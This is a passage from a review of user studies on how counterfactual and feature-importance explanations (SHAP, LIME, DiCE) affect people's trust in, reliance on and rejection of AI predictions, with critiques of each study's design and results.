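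In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew (2023) had seven therapists and ten laypeople watch videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth and rate the quality of the movement. Participants rated each video first on their own, then again after seeing the AI's rating. In one condition, the AI's rating came with a chart of the three most important features according to SHAP. In the other, participants also got a written description of DiCE counterfactuals. Everyone took part in both conditions, with eight ratings in each, and the AI was wrong in five of the eight.

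When participants saw a wrong AI rating, their own ratings got worse. The therapists' F1 score fell by 8.6 points with SHAP alone and by 2.8 with both explanations. The laypeople's score fell by 18.0 and 14.0 points, respectively. Lee and Chew also found that 29 more out of 136 final decisions were correct when participants had both explanations.

People made those extra correct decisions by rejecting the AI more often. The table compares the condition with both explanations to the one with SHAP alone.

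| | Extra rejections of wrong AI ratings | Extra rejections of right AI ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 11 of 35 (31%) | 6 of 21 (29%) |
| Laypeople | 28 of 50 (56%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |

The therapists became more sceptical of the AI's right and wrong ratings by almost the same amount. This improved their results only because the AI was usually wrong in the study, although it was much more accurate in normal use. The laypeople seem to have become more selective, but the counterfactuals can hardly explain all of the difference. F1 scores and counts aren't directly comparable, but a fall in F1 that was only 4 points smaller is hard to reconcile with 28 extra correct decisions out of 50. The laypeople had probably rated the videos better in this condition before they saw any explanation. The smaller falls in F1 are therefore better evidence than the counts, and they suggest a modest benefit.

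All three experiments suggest that counterfactuals help people reject wrong outputs. What they do to the acceptance of right outputs is less clear.

Relying on an AI more often does not necessarily mean using better judgment. In the experiment by Röber and colleagues, people could choose between the AI's price estimate and their own, and those with interval counterfactuals chose the AI's significantly more often than the control group did. This effect disappeared when participants could not see three of the ten features. Following the AI was generally a good strategy because its errors were smaller than people's own, but Röber and colleagues did not report whether participants could tell which of its estimates were wrong.

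They also found that only interval counterfactuals significantly improved people's own price estimates when the AI's estimate was visible, and concluded that intervals are superior. But the reductions in error were close (0.164 for intervals, 0.123 for exact counterfactuals and 0.097 for importance scores, in the units of their analysis), and no explanation was significantly better than another. People could also have improved their estimates by moving them towards the AI's, without understanding how the AI worked.

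### Satisfaction with the explanation

Participants often preferred feature importances to counterfactuals. In Cau and Spano's experiment, people found the SHAP charts easier to understand than the counterfactuals. Hase and Bansal's participants rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction, on a scale of 1 to 7. For tabular data, LIME averaged 5.4, the Composite method 5.1 and Decision Boundary 4.6.

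These ratings did not show which explanations improved people's predictions. The Composite method was among the highest rated but did not clearly improve them. On the film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer, so there may be no relationship.

Lee and Chew's participants trusted the AI much more when they saw SHAP alone (73.8 out of 100) than when they saw SHAP with counterfactuals (45.2). They also found the version with counterfactuals less useful and more frustrating. Lee and Chew consider the lower trust score more accurate, because the AI was right in only three of the eight cases (37.5%). But if it had been right in six, 73.8 would have almost matched its success rate. The experiment would have needed AIs with different success rates to show whether counterfactuals make trust more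 accurate or just lower it.

The format may also have mattered, since the importances came as a chart and the counterfactuals as text. Preferences also depend on what counterfactuals are compared with. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), people trusted counterfactuals more than causal explanations, which give a feature's value as a reason for the prediction, by 0.88 standard deviations. They found the causal explanations less satisfying than even a plain description.

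In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), about 200 people rated counterfactuals on qualities such as completeness, fairness and complexity. The best predictors of satisfaction were trust and whether the suggested change seemed feasible. A counterfactual whose strange change reveals a flaw in the model may therefore get a low rating, even though a developer would learn more from it than from a more feasible one.

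### Both kinds together

To test whether feature importances and counterfactuals work better together, an experiment needs one group that gets only importances, one that gets only counterfactuals, and one that gets both. None of these experiments had all three groups for exactly these two kinds of explanation.

| Experiment | Importances alone | Counterfactuals alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
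| Hase and Bansal | yes | yes | with a rule and a similar example added |
| Wang and Yin | yes | yes | no |
| Lee and Chew | yes | no | yes |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | yes | yes | no |
| Cau and Spano | yes | yes | no |
| Röber and colleagues | yes | yes | no |
| *Relevant Irrelevance* | no | yes | with alterfactuals |

Lee and Chew came closest, but they can't show whether the counterfactuals would have worked as well without the SHAP chart. They also let DiCE change only features that SHAP had identified as important, so the counterfactuals could never show a low-ranked feature flipping the prediction, the case in which they would add most to a ranking.

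*Relevant Irrelevance* has the right design, since it tested counterfactuals alone, alterfactuals alone, both together and neither, but it didn't include feature importances. The combination clearly beat counterfactuals alone but scored only about 0.2 standard deviations higher than alterfactuals alone, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the alterfactuals.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of explanation, partly because of participants' comments. One complained that the counterfactuals showed "how the algorithm could have decided differently but not why". Others found the changes too extreme, with very large numbers of convictions or big differences in age. DiCE had generated these examples at random, so a method that keeps changes small might have received fewer complaints.

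### Why the results are mixed

One possible reason is that people had too much to read. LIME improved accuracy on table rows by 11 points, while the Composite method, which included LIME's importances, improved it by less than one. In Lee and Chew's experiment, adding counterfactuals raised the average time per decision from 57 to 75 seconds. But Ibrahim's participants who saw only the top SHAP feature in each direction gained less than those who saw the full list. And when the AI was right, Cau and Spano's participants found the decisions easier with counterfactuals, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Overload may explain the result for a display with four kinds of explanation, but it's a less convincing reason for the result with three counterfactuals.

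The tasks may also have been too simple for explanations to help much. The recidivism model used only six features, and participants mentioned age and criminal history as important whether or not they saw an explanation. If this were the main problem, explanations should have helped more on an unfamiliar task, but in Wang and Yin's experiment they helped less on the task about forests than on the one about defendants.

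Small samples are a serious problem in Hase and Bansal's study, whose confidence intervals include both useful improvements and no improvement, and in Lee and Chew's, which had 17 participants. But small samples can't explain every failure to find an improvement, because Ibrahim and colleagues found no overall improvement with 559 participants.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) explores using AI models in place of participants to collect more responses more cheaply. It compares the models' results with those of people, who did best with counterfactuals, less well with a causal sentence about one feature, and worst with neither. AI models would be of little use for studying overload, since reading tables doesn't tire them.

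People may also mistake a counterfactual about the model for a fact about the world. The symptom checker in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Symptom Checker* (2022) suggested that a user had temporal arteritis, an inflammation of blood vessels in the head. It said it would have suggested a migraine if the user's scalp and jaw hadn't hurt. Participants understood this less well than a counterfactual about nausea, a well-known migraine symptom. The researchers suspect that participants wondered whether the pain could have another serious cause, such as a stroke. That is a reasonable question about the patient, but the counterfactual described only how the app would respond to different symptoms.

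Comparing counterfactuals with the real world may help people spot a model's mistakes, while making it harder for them to predict what the model will do. One of Ibrahim's participants thought the algorithm was "off base" because a counterfactual showed that it would have given a lower risk score to a defendant with more juvenile misdemeanors. The counterfactual described the model correctly, and it gave the participant a good reason to doubt the score, since it is hard to believe that more offences make someone less likely to reoffend.

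This could explain why counterfactuals seemed to help people reject wrong outputs but did not reliably help them predict outputs. It would also fit the weak results for forests, since people who know little about trees can't tell whether a counterfactual about them is absurd. Röber and colleagues asked participants for both the true price of each new house and the AI's estimate, so their data could help test this idea. If people confuse the model with the world, a counterfactual about the model should shift both answers in the same direction, even for houses where the model is clearly wrong.
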